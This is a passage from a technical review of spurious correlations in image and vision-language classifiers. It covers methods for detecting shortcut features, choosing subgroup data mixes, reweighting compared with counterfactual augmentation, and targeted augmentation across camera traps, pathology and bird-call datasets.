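Under the original test, 10 of 30 placebos passed as genuine biases, but all 26 real edits moved the margin by much more than their placebos did. Alavi then also required every edit to beat a placebo, and reran the tests. In a check with a second set of placebos, false confirmations fell from 14 of 64 to none, and every bias confirmed in the first round stayed confirmed. Alavi added this requirement after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested on new data.

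The experiments also don't show how well the trial edit separates true hypotheses from plausible false ones. In the first round, it rejected none of the 89 hypotheses it could test. The available edits all targeted genuine biases of the benchmarks, so none of those hypotheses was false. Hypotheses about sailboats and seagulls were dropped only because no edit existed for them.

### Flipped predictions and moved margins

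Counting how many predictions an edit flips is simpler than measuring margins, but it can miss artefacts when several support the same prediction. Alavi gives an example in which the true feature contributes 1.0 to the score for the right class and two artefacts contribute 0.8 each, for a total of 2.6. Reversing one artefact gives 1.0 + 0.8 − 0.8 = 1.0, which is still positive, so the prediction doesn't change. Reversing both gives 1.0 − 1.6 = −0.6, and the prediction is wrong. A test that reverses one artefact at a time would therefore count no flips, although each reversal lowers the margin by 1.6.

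In the experiment with eight added features, randomising any one of them changed at most 1.3% of predictions, and the test based on flipped predictions found no bias in three of five runs. The margin test found all eight features in every run, within two or three rounds of testing and retraining. But the margin test can also flag features too weak to cause errors once the stronger ones are gone.

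Counterfactual bias insertion also counts flipped predictions. If frames or pen marks usually support the same answer as rulers, a network may therefore still rely on rulers even when inserting them flips few predictions.

### Models that read images and text

Models that read both images and text are often used for tasks, such as image search, that have no error rate to start from. In *SPELUNKA*, Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) therefore compare frequencies. Their program captions a whole image collection, extracts the things mentioned, and checks whether any appear more often in a model's top results for a query than in the collection overall. When they searched a set of faces for "person", AIMv2's top results over-represented Asian women by 18.7 percentage points and smiling people by 12.3. They repeated the search on a second set of faces with several models, and 14 of 15 associations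 were in the same direction.

The captions contain errors, but these need not reverse a finding. If the captioner mentions a feature in a share α of the pictures that have it and a share β of those that don't, then

$$\Delta_{\text{observed}} = (\alpha - \beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}$$

on average, so the direction is right whenever α is larger than β. This assumes that the captioner is equally accurate on the top results and on the rest. That could fail if the captioner and the search model share the same biases.

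In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) ask GPT-4 which things usually accompany an object, then use an object detector to find pictures with and without these cues. In everyday scenes from the COCO dataset, GPT-4o-mini recognised objects 88.0% of the time with the most influential cue present and 67.6% without it. For Qwen3.5, a small open model from February 2026, the figures were 96.9% and 86.4%. When the object was absent, Qwen3.5 still reported it in 6.8% of pictures with the cue and 0.3% of those without. These gaps are somewhat inflated, because the researchers kept only the cue with the largest gap for each object. Naming the cue in the prompt did not reliably help the three models they tested with different prompts.

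Neither program edits the pictures, so other differences between pictures could explain the results. A fire hydrant away from a road might also be smaller or partly hidden, which would lower recognition even if the model ignored roads. The findings are therefore useful for choosing which artefacts to test with a trial edit, but the edit would give stronger evidence that the model relies on them.

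Searching for artefacts is still necessary with larger models. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) covers 194 models and finds that the benefit of scale becomes negligible when several biases occur together.

### What training data alone cannot show

All of these methods can reveal which features a model uses, but none can work out from the training data alone which of those features are spurious. Suppose every training picture shows either a cow on grass, labelled 0, or a camel on sand, labelled 1. The labels might stand for the animal or for the habitat. A cow on sand should get a 0 if they stand for the animal and a 1 if they stand for the habitat, and any classifier must give one answer or the other. Across the pictures where animal and background disagree, its accuracies under the two readings therefore add up to exactly 1:

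$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{animal}} + \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{habitat}} = 1$$

At least one of them is 50% or lower, no matter how good the classifier is. Alavi proves that this also holds when the two features usually, but not always, match the label. The strength of a correlation doesn't show whether it is spurious either, since Steinmann and colleagues point out that even a perfect correlation can be.

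Jain and colleagues identify a related limit, which is that worst-group accuracy has no definite meaning without some idea of which subgroups matter. For any imperfect classifier, one could define a subgroup containing only its mistakes, on which its accuracy is zero.

Each method relies on outside knowledge. In SpRAy, it comes from the person who inspects the clusters. TAB assumes that the exceptions are rare and slow to learn, while Auto-D3M assumes that predictions for a subgroup depend on that subgroup's own training examples. MD-PEEL uses a language model to separate what belongs to the object from its context. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair, the language model classified blond hair as context.

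## Which subgroups need more data, and is making it better than reweighting?

Once tests have shown that a model relies on an artefact, developers have to decide how many examples each subgroup should have. The usual rule is to make all subgroups the same size. In the cow-and-camel example, that means finding or making 450 more cows on sand and 450 more camels on grass. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* that many unequal mixes do about as well as an equal one, which matters when rare examples are expensive.

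### What makes a mix good

Pan and colleagues describe each picture by two attributes with values of +1 or −1. In the example, $a_1$ is the animal (cow or camel) and $a_2$ is the background (grass or sand). A network turns the picture into numerical features. The features for attribute *n* follow a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, whose centre depends on the attribute's value:

$$z_n \mid a_n \sim \mathcal{N}(a_n\mu_n,\, \Sigma_n), \qquad m_n = \mu_n^\top \Sigma_n^{-1} \mu_n$$

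The animal features of cows therefore scatter around $\mu_1$ and those of camels around $-\mu_1$. The attribute's separability, $m_n$, is higher when the two clouds are further apart relative to their spread. With a single feature it equals μ²/σ², so a separability of 2 puts each centre 1.4 standard deviations from the midpoint.

For any mix of the four subgroups, the researchers work out which linear classifier has the highest accuracy on that mix. Two numbers describe this classifier: τ is the weight it gives the background relative to the animal, and *b* is a general lean towards one label. Its accuracy on a subgroup is

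$$\mathrm{Acc}_{a} = \frac{1}{2}\left[1 + \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{m_1 + a_1 a_2\,\tau\, m_2 + a_1 b}{\sqrt{2\,(m_1 + \tau^2 m_2)}}\right)\right]$$

where erf, the error function, converts a distance along a bell curve into a probability. The product $a_1a_2$ is +1 when the background matches the animal and −1 when it doesn't, so using the background helps the common subgroups and hurts the rare ones. (The formula printed in the paper has different signs for the negative class, which would put its accuracy below 50%. This version agrees with the paper's appendix.)

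In the cow-and-camel mix, 95% of backgrounds match. With both separabilities set to 2, τ ≈ 0.55 for the best classifier, which is 97.3% accurate on the common subgroups and 70.9% accurate on the rare ones. Average group accuracy, the mean of the four subgroup accuracies, is 84.1%. With an equal mix, τ = 0, *b* = 0, and accuracy is 92.1% on every subgroup.

Pan and colleagues calculated the average group accuracy for 117,649 mixes at these separabilities. The equal mix scored 0.921, and a tenth of the mixes scored at least 0.918.

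The formula explains some of these mixes, because any mix with equal numbers of cows and camels, and the same split of backgrounds for both, also gives τ = 0 and *b* = 0. For example, 450 cows and 450 camels on grass with 50 of each on sand would score exactly 92.1%. Sand is rare in this mix, but it no longer helps predict the animal. Inserting frames at random into skin photographs has a similar effect.

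However, the theory assumes unlimited data from every subgroup. It can't show whether 50 actual pictures of cows on sand would be enough.

### Which subgroup to enlarge next

Three proportions define a mix: the share of pictures that show cows (β), the share of cows on grass ($\alpha_+$) and the share of camels on sand ($\alpha_-$). To find the most useful change, Pan and colleagues calculate how average group accuracy *A* responds to each proportion *p*. Writing $f_a$ for the fraction inside erf above, the gradient is

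$$\frac{\partial A}{\partial p} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{a} \frac{e^{-f_a^2}}{\sqrt{\pi}}\left(\frac{\partial f_a}{\partial \tau}\frac{\partial \tau}{\partial p} + \frac{\partial f_a}{\partial b}\frac{\partial b}{\partial p}\right)$$

Changing the mix changes the classifier's τ and *b*, which changes its accuracy on each subgroup. The factor $e^{-f_a^2}$ is largest for subgroups where accuracy is close to 50%, so their accuracy changes most. The researchers move the mix a small step in the direction of the gradient, recalculate and repeat.

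On real data, nobody knows the separabilities in advance. Pan and colleagues estimate them by training one standard model, measuring its accuracy on the four subgroups, and using those accuracies to solve the formula for the separabilities.

The subgroup that needs the most new data is not always the rarest. One of their Waterbirds-style training sets had 9,000 pictures, divided very unevenly between two classes and two backgrounds:

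| Class and background | Original | Equal mix | Gradient's mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1, background 1 | 1,124 | 6,404 | 5,799 |
| Class 1, background 2 | 28 | 6,404 | 857 |
| Class 2, background 1 | 6,404 | 6,404 | 6,404 |
| Class 2, background 2 | 1,444 | 6,404 | 811 |

The gradient's mix adds 4,675 pictures to the subgroup that started with 1,124 and only 829 to the subgroup that started with 28. Background 1 then appears in 87% of one class's pictures and 89% of the other's, so the background barely helps predict the class.

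Pan and colleagues made both mixes by repeating existing pictures. The equal mix repeats each of the 28 rare pictures about 229 times, and the gradient's mix repeats each about 31 times. Worst-group accuracy was 37.6% with the original data, 36.6% with the equal mix and 54.1% with the gradient's mix.

This advantage depends on the classes being unequal as well as biased. When the classes are equal and the bias is equally strong in both, as with the cows and camels, the gradient points straight towards an equal mix. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method then gives no better guidance than balancing.

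### Results on real data

The researchers trained models on 343 mixes of each of four datasets: their own versions of Waterbirds and UrbanCars, part of CelebA, and part of CivilComments, a collection of online comments. On all four, many unequal mixes matched the equal one, and some did better. On Waterbirds, the equal mix had an average group accuracy of 95.3%, while the best tenth of mixes scored between 95.9% and 96.6%. Some of that lead is probably luck, because these were the best of 343 runs, with only one run per mix, and in theory no mix can beat the equal one.

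From three starting mixes on each dataset, they also compared following the gradient with moving directly towards balance, adding or removing the same number of examples each way. After 15 steps, following the gradient gave higher worst-group accuracy in all 12 comparisons, by 1.4 to 12.2 percentage points. Each comparison had three runs, and the improvement in average group accuracy was statistically significant in seven of the 12.

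But the researchers chose starting mixes where the theory predicted a large advantage for the gradient, and in all three, one class made up at least 86% of the data. Their separability estimates for the spurious attribute are also suspiciously round, at exactly 2.0 on two datasets and 8.0 on a third, so the solver may have stopped at a preset value. A simpler version that uses only the signs of the gradient is less sensitive to such errors. Its results on one Waterbirds mix stayed the same when the researchers changed the estimates by 10%.

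### When balancing fails

Balancing one attribute can make another problem worse. *Mind the graph when balancing data for fairness or robustness* (Schrouff and colleagues, 2024), cited by Pan and colleagues, gives a causal analysis of when balancing works. In an invented example of failure, one photographer took all 25 pictures of cows on sand and signed them, so the signature is on 5% of the cow pictures and none of the camel pictures. Copying the signed pictures until half the cows are on sand would put the signature on half the cow pictures. The background would no longer predict the animal, but the signature would predict it much better than before.

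In other cases, balancing has little effect because the model barely distinguishes the subgroups. Pan and colleagues cite *Representation invariance and allocation* (2025), by Alloula and colleagues, which relates the effect of the mix to how far apart the subgroups lie in the model's internal features. Pan and colleagues' own formula is consistent with this in the extreme case. If the background's separability is zero, τ has no effect on accuracy, and so neither does the mix of backgrounds.

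### What reweighting achieves in theory

Reweighting works only with existing examples. It can multiply the loss on rare subgroups (upweighting) or discard examples from common ones (downsampling). Welfert, Stromberg and Sankar (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees of Data Augmented Last Layer Retraining Methods*, proved that with unlimited data the two lead to the same classifier. If subgroup *g* has a share $\pi_g$ of the data, upweighting multiplies its loss by $1/(4\pi_g)$, and the shares cancel:

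$$\sum_g \pi_g \cdot \frac{1}{4\pi_g}\, \mathbb{E}[\ell \mid g] = \frac{1}{4}\sum_g \mathbb{E}[\ell \mid g]$$

The right-hand side is the average loss on a dataset with four equal subgroups, which is what downsampling produces. This holds for any loss and any distribution of the data.

Their other results assume that features follow normal distributions and that only the network's last layer is retrained, as in DFR. They find that both kinds of reweighting reach the same worst-group accuracy. In Pan and colleagues' notation, this accuracy is $\Phi(\sqrt{m_1})$, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a separability of 2, it is 92.1%, the same as for the equal mix above.

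Welfert and colleagues also analysed mixing, which makes new examples by blending the features of two examples that have the same label but different backgrounds. Mixing is simple, but it has the same upper limit. Exceeding that limit would require features that separate the classes better.

The methods differ when data is limited. In the theory, the squared error in the classifier's weights shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* for upweighting, where *n* is the size of the whole dataset, and to $1/n_{\min}$ for downsampling, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the rare subgroups. In simulations, the three methods converged at similar rates, except that downsampling did worse than the other two when data was very scarce. The formula for upweighting doesn't explicitly account for the size of each subgroup, so it doesn't guarantee that ten examples will be enough.

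The methods also came out close together on real images, here with the published errors converted to worst-group accuracy:

| Last-layer training | Coloured digits | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.9% | 43.3% | 85.5% |
| Upweighting | 94.6% | 78.3% | 90.0% |
| Downsampling | 93.0% | 80.7% | 90.1% |
| Mixing | 93.8% | 77.1% | 90.0% |

Reweighting also depends heavily on correct subgroup labels, a problem that Welfert, Stromberg and Sankar (2025) analyse in *Fairness-Enhancing Data Augmentation Methods for Worst-Group Accuracy*. Suppose 5% of the backgrounds in the cow pictures are mislabelled. About 24 of the 475 cows on grass then join the 24 correctly labelled cows on sand, so only half of the cows labelled "sand" are on sand. After reweighting, cows on sand have 25% of the influence in their class instead of 50%. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) found in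 *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise via Regularized Annotation* that with very noisy labels, both upweighting and downsampling approach the worst-group accuracy of standard training.

### When a subgroup has ten members

Suppose a training set has only ten images of camels on grass and 475 of camels on sand. Reweighting can give the two groups equal influence, but it can't add new images. Whether ten are enough depends on what the network has already learned.

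If a network already has good features for the animal, as Kirichenko and colleagues' pretrained networks did, ten examples may be enough to shift weight away from the background. A network without such features can memorise the ten pictures instead. Its loss on them is then close to zero, so multiplying that loss by 50 makes little difference.

New examples can add variety that the rare subgroup lacks. Pasting the 475 camels from sand onto grass produces 475 different camels on grass, in different poses and lighting. The person making the edits also adds a fact missing from the data, that changing the background doesn't change the label. This works even if the original data has no camels on grass, whereas reweighting needs existing examples. Slight variations on the same ten pictures would add much less.

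### Making examples from the model's mistakes

Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023) introduced counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*. CFKD makes new examples by finding what would change the model's answer.

An image generator alters a training picture until the classifier changes its prediction. In the 2023 version, it continues until the classifier is 80% confident in the new prediction. A teacher, either a human expert or another model, then judges whether the edit changed the feature that should determine the label. If the edit changed only something irrelevant, the picture is added to the training set with its original label, and the classifier is retrained.

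Suppose a smile detector relies on a watermark that is usually darker on pictures of smiling people. To turn "not smiling" into "smiling", the generator may darken the watermark and leave the mouth unchanged. The teacher rejects the change, and the picture becomes a new example of an unsmiling person with a dark watermark. The training set lacked such examples, and this method adds them without anyone having to suspect the watermark beforehand.

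Bender and colleagues developed the method while studying a network that classified ovarian follicles in rat tissue. Heat maps showed that the network wasn't using the expected features but didn't reveal what it used instead. The edited images suggested that a classifier trained on these follicles relied on their size.

Versions of CFKD differ in what they do when an edit changes a picture's correct label. The 2023 paper and *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) add such pictures with their new labels. More recent work discards them, including *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), which uses CFKD with a new image generator.

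### A direct comparison on scarce data

Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender compared CFKD with reweighting in their 2026 *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. Bender is also the first author of the paper that introduced CFKD, so the comparison was not an independent test of the method.

The experiments covered five image tasks. In Squares, an artificial dataset, the brightness of a small square determines the label and the brightness of the background is a spurious cue. In two CelebA tasks, the network had to recognise smiles despite a watermark, or blond hair despite its correlation with gender. Camelyon17 contains tissue images in which a colour cast from the hospital's equipment accompanies cancer. The fifth task used the follicle images.

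Delzer and Bender made two versions of every source except the follicles, for a total of nine datasets. In the symmetric version, 98% of each class had the expected spurious feature, while in the asymmetric version only one class was biased. The eight symmetric and asymmetric datasets each had 800 training and 200 validation images, with eight training and two validation images in each rare subgroup. The follicle dataset kept its natural proportions, and its smallest subgroup had 93 training images.

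The researchers trained a ResNet-18 network from scratch on each dataset and then tried to correct it with five methods. DFR and GroupDRO rebalance the influence of existing images. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC look for a direction in the network's internal features that represents the artefact. P-ClArC removes that direction from every image's features, while RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to it. CFKD was the only method that added images.

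The table gives average group accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, in percent. All methods except CFKD had the true subgroup labels.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | GroupDRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
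| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
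| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets, but the highest worst-group accuracy on only four. It beat both reweighting methods in average group accuracy on eight datasets and in worst-group accuracy on six. It failed on asymmetric Camelyon17, where worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

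DFR's results show how reweighting can stall. On eight datasets, its balanced training set had only 32 images, all taken from the data the network had already trained on. In most cases the network already classified all 32 correctly, so it had almost no loss left to learn from. On the follicle dataset, DFR had 372 images, and the network initially classified only 81.6% of them correctly. DFR came within 1.2 points of CFKD's average group accuracy on that dataset, a negligible difference on a test set of about 150 images.

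DFR evidently failed on the simpler datasets because it lacked suitable examples. The networks' features were evidently good enough, since in Delzer and Bender's experiments CFKD also retrained only the last layer, starting from the same networks, and reached 94.5% on symmetric Squares. They suggest that DFR may also have failed because it changes only the last layer, but this result makes that unlikely.

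The study tested both reweighting methods under unfavourable conditions. It fitted DFR on images the network had already seen, although Kirichenko and colleagues recommend using unseen images. It also used GroupDRO to correct a network that had already memorised the rare examples, although GroupDRO normally trains a network from the start. The researchers did this so that every method would start with the same network and data. The comparison is therefore good evidence for adding examples when a biased network already exists and each rare subgroup has about eight images, but much weaker evidence for doing so with pretrained networks or subgroups of a hundred images or more.

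### The cost of subgroup labels

To see what happens without true subgroup labels, Delzer and Bender tried to recover them by clustering heat maps with SpRAy. They got usable labels on only five of the nine datasets, and usually had to draw the clusters by hand. Only 20% of the images that SpRAy put in one rare subgroup belonged there. With SpRAy's labels on the follicle data, DFR's average group accuracy fell from 82.7% to 76.1%, and RR-ClArC's fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, which is worse than no correction.

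CFKD doesn't need subgroup labels, but its teacher has to make many judgements. Bender and colleagues generated four edits for each training and validation image, or about 4,000 for a dataset of 1,000. Labelling the spurious feature directly would take only 1,000 judgements, once someone knew what it was. The teacher in the study was a model trained on unbiased data, and they point out that anyone who has such data should just train the classifier on it. They also suggest having an expert judge whole clusters of similar edits at once to reduce the number of judgements.

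### Choosing a model with two validation images

Scarce data also makes it hard to tell which corrected model is best. With two validation images in a rare subgroup, measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and one image changes average group accuracy by 12.5 points. A model that gets 40% of such images right would have a 16% chance of getting both right, if its errors on the two were independent.

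The problem was worst for methods with many settings. On asymmetric CelebA Blond, P-ClArC scored highest on validation when applied at the network's first layer, but highest on test at the sixth. RR-ClArC's validation scores on the follicles had no useful relation to its test scores when the labels came from SpRAy. GroupDRO and DFR had fewer settings, so there were fewer chances to pick a model that scored well on validation by chance.

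The researchers kept CFKD's default settings and used feedback accuracy to decide when to stop training. Feedback accuracy is the share of edits that the teacher accepts as real changes of class, so it requires no subgroup labels. CFKD still failed on asymmetric Camelyon17. The edited tissue images looked plausible to the researchers, who couldn't identify what was wrong with them.

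## What should an augmentation change, and what should it leave alone?

The hospitals that supplied the Camelyon17 tissue images differ in their patients as well as their stain colours. At two of the three training hospitals, most patients had earlier-stage breast cancer, while nearly half the patients at the third had later-stage cancer. Stain colour is spurious, but cancer stage affects how the tissue looks, so an augmentation that erased every difference between the hospitals would also erase useful information.

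Earlier work on unfamiliar places mostly aimed to make models ignore every feature that varies from place to place. Gao and colleagues argued that some of these features are useful and that an augmentation should keep them.

### Four kinds of feature

Gao and colleagues' main example is iWildCam, a collection of animal photographs taken by fixed cameras called camera traps. The task is to name the species in each photograph, including those from cameras that supplied no training pictures. They classify each feature by whether it varies between cameras and whether it predicts the species across all cameras.

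| | Doesn't vary between cameras | Varies between cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the species | The animal itself ($x_{\text{obj}}$) | Habitat, such as savanna or forest ($x_{\text{robust}}$) |
| Doesn't predict the species | Which way the animal faces ($x_{\text{noise}}$) | Incidental background, such as two trees or three ($x_{\text{spu}}$) |

Habitat helps identify a species. African elephants, for example, live in Kenya's savannas and not in Guatemala's forests. Habitat is sometimes necessary, because many of the animals are too blurred, distant or camouflaged to identify on their own. The number of trees is irrelevant to the species, but every picture from one camera has nearly the same background. If a training camera has photographed no animals except leopards, a model can identify the animals in that camera's training pictures from the trees alone.

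Generic augmentation changes only $x_{\text{noise}}$, and targeted augmentation changes only $x_{\text{spu}}$. Gao and colleagues compare them with a third type, domain-invariant augmentation, which randomises everything that varies between places:

$$A_{\text{invariant}}(x) = f(x_{\text{obj}},\, x_{\text{noise}},\, x'_{\text{robust}},\, x'_{\text{spu}})$$

Whether habitat is worth keeping depends on where the model will be used. Gao and colleagues assume that the new cameras come from the same population as the training cameras, so elephants will still appear in the same kinds of habitat. For photos taken in a zoo, habitat would be as misleading as the trees.

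### Why the number of places matters

Gao and colleagues analyse the three types of augmentation in a simple linear model. Each place *d* has hidden attributes, some useful and some spurious, all drawn from a normal distribution with variance τ². A picture taken there shows these attributes with added noise of variance σ². The label is a weighted sum of the object's features and the place's useful attributes, plus random noise, where $\beta_{\text{robust}}$ denotes the weights on the useful attributes.

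The variance ratio γ² = τ²/σ² measures how much places differ from one another compared with pictures from the same place.

The spurious attributes are unrelated to the label across all possible places, but some of them match it by chance in a limited set of training places. If there are more attributes than places, the model can use them to recognise each place and infer its habitat, which fails at a new place. Taking more pictures at the same places doesn't help, and the theorems below assume unlimited pictures from each.

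The theorems concern excess risk, which is how much larger a model's squared error at new places is than that of the best possible linear model. Let *D* be the number of training places, $p_{\text{robust}}$ the number of useful attributes and $p_{\text{dom}}$ the number of useful and spurious attributes together. Without augmentation, or with generic augmentation, and with fewer places than attributes, the expected excess risk is at least

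$$\frac{\tau^2\gamma^2\lVert\beta_{\text{robust}}\rVert^2}{1+\gamma^2}\left(1-\frac{D}{p_{\text{dom}}}\right)$$

In Theorem 1, the training places can vary in at most *D* independent directions, and the model learns nothing about the remaining $p_{\text{dom}} - D$. On average, those directions contain a fraction $(p_{\text{dom}} - D)/p_{\text{dom}}$ of the useful signal, which the model misses.

Theorem 2 gives an upper limit for targeted augmentation:

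$$\frac{\tau^2\gamma^2\lVert\beta_{\text{robust}}\rVert^2}{1+\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{D}+\frac{2(p_{\text{robust}}+2)\log(4Dp_{\text{robust}})}{D(1+\gamma^2 r)^2}\right)$$

Here *r* is any number between 0 and 1 for which *D* exceeds $2(p_{\text{robust}}+2)\log(4Dp_{\text{robust}})/(1-r)^2$. Randomising the spurious attributes drives their weights to zero, so the model only has to learn the useful ones. The limit depends on $p_{\text{robust}}$ instead of $p_{\text{dom}}$ and shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*D*.

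With domain-invariant augmentation, the model gives no weight to either kind of attribute. According to Theorem 4, its excess risk is exactly

$$\frac{\tau^2\gamma^2\lVert\beta_{\text{robust}}\rVert^2}{1+\gamma^2}$$

*D* doesn't appear in this expression, so no number of training places reduces the error.

Suppose γ² is 10, and there are 5 useful attributes, 500 spurious ones and 200 training places. We can set *r* to 0.2 because that requires just over 181 places. The table gives excess risk in units of $\tau^2\lVert\beta_{\text{robust}}\rVert^2$, which is the variance that habitat contributes to the label.

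| Augmentation | Calculation | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| None or generic | (10/11) × (1 − 200/505) | At least 0.549 |
| Targeted | (10/11) × (1/200 + 14 log 4000 / 1,800) | At most 0.063 |
| Domain-invariant | 10/11 | 0.909 |

Without targeted augmentation, the lower limit doesn't fall to 0.063 until there are about 470 training places. Randomising everything is no better than leaving the data alone, because the proof of Theorem 1 implies that an unaugmented model's excess risk can't exceed 0.909 either.

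In simulations with the same numbers of attributes and 100,000 examples, the methods behaved as the theorems predict. With only 5,000 examples, generic augmentation also helped, because it stopped the model from memorising individual examples by their noise. At this size, randomising everything did better than no augmentation when there were few training places, but worse when there were many.

### Three experiments with real data

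Gao and colleagues tested one targeted augmentation on each of three datasets. On iWildCam, which has 243 training cameras, they cut each animal out of its picture and pasted it onto an empty picture from a camera that had photographed the same species. This changes the incidental background but roughly preserves the habitat. For comparison, they also tried pasting animals only within the same country, using rough coordinates that were available for about half the cameras. The two rules worked about equally well at new cameras, with scores of 36.5 and 36.7, so matching cameras by species seems to be a good substitute for knowing where they are.

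However, the rule doesn't break every link between background and animal. If a camera has photographed only elephants, only elephants will be pasted onto its background, so that background still predicts elephants.

The augmentation for Camelyon17 was stain colour jitter, an existing technique from pathology. It converted each pixel's colour into amounts of dye, randomly scaled those amounts by at most 10% in either direction, and converted the result back into a colour. The shapes of the cells, which carry the information about cancer stage, stayed the same.

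The third dataset, BirdCalls, was new. It contains 4,897 five-second recordings from 12 microphones in Hawaii, the south-western Amazon and the north-eastern United States, and the task is to recognise 31 bird species. Nine microphones supplied the training data and three supplied the test data. Insect calls and other background sounds indicate the habitat, while the microphone's settings and low-level noise are spurious. The researchers turned the recordings into spectrograms (pictures of sound), pasted each bird call onto a recording from the same region that had no birds in it, and varied the colours to imitate different volume settings.

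They compared these methods with generic augmentations and with algorithms designed to remove differences between places. The table shows results at places that were not in the training data. Macro F1 averages the F1 score over all species, so rare species count as much as common ones.

| Dataset and measure | No augmentation | Best baseline | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 30.2 | 33.3 | 36.5 |
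| Camelyon17, accuracy | 65.2% | 75.3% | 90.5% |
| BirdCalls, macro F1 | 27.8 | 31.8 | 37.8 |

The best baseline was RandAugment (random combinations of standard image changes) on the first two datasets and random frequency filters on BirdCalls. The differences are several times larger than the standard errors, which come from 5 runs on iWildCam and 20 on each of the other two. Targeted augmentation also raised scores at familiar places on all three datasets, by 3.7 to 7.4 points over no augmentation.

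Some generic augmentations reduced performance. CutMix, which replaces part of one picture with part of another, lowered accuracy at the new Camelyon17 hospital from 65.2% to 60.9%, perhaps because it mixed different types of cells. On BirdCalls, varying the colours without pasting lowered the score from 27.8 to 26.1, so the gain there depended on the pasting.

### What happens when the habitat is randomised too

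Gao and colleagues tested whether preserving habitat mattered by removing the restriction on where to paste, so that animals could appear in front of any training camera and bird calls in any region.

| Dataset (macro F1 at new places) | No augmentation | Paste anywhere | Paste in a similar habitat |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 30.2 | 34.7 | 36.5 |
| BirdCalls | 27.8 | 33.7 | 37.8 |

Preserving habitat raised scores by 1.8 points on iWildCam and 4.1 on BirdCalls. Testing only on familiar microphones would not have shown the BirdCalls gain, because there pasting anywhere scored 76.0 and pasting within the region scored 75.6.

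These results support the principle but suggest that it matters less than the theory predicts. In the linear model with unlimited pictures, randomising everything is never better than doing nothing. In the experiments, it achieved 4.5 of the 6.3 points gained on iWildCam and 5.9 of the 10.0 gained on BirdCalls. One likely reason is that the datasets are small, as in the simulations with 5,000 examples. Another is that the researchers tuned the probability of pasting between 50% and 90%, so some pictures kept their real habitat even when pasting was unrestricted. If nobody knows which differences between places are useful, randomising all of them some of the time may therefore be worth trying.

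### Smaller gains with a larger model

The gains were smaller when the researchers started from CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and text from the internet, and fine-tuned it (continued its training) on each dataset. At new places, targeted augmentation raised its macro F1 on iWildCam from 43.5 to 45.5 and its accuracy on Camelyon17 from 96.0% to 97.1%.

So switching to CLIP without targeted augmentation helped more than adding targeted augmentation to the smaller networks, which had reached 36.5% and 90.5%. But an increase from 96.0% to 97.1% removes more than a quarter of the remaining errors.

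### Effective robustness

A higher score at new places doesn't necessarily mean that a model is more robust to the change of place, because models that are better in general tend to score higher everywhere. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of two models, one with 80% accuracy on the standard test and 75% on a shifted one, and the other with 90% and 76%. The second model scores slightly higher on the shifted test, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

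They therefore fit a trend to ordinary models, which predicts shifted accuracy from standard accuracy. Effective robustness is how far a model lies above this trend. If *b* is the trend, $\mathrm{acc}_1$ the standard accuracy and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ the shifted accuracy, then

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - b\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

If ordinary models with 90% standard accuracy usually reach 74% on the shifted test, the second model's effective robustness is 2 points.

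In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found a linear trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance on iWildCam, and Gao and colleagues plotted their own results against it. Models trained with targeted augmentation were above the line, so they had effective robustness. Generic augmentations moved models up along the line, as ordinary improvements to a model do.

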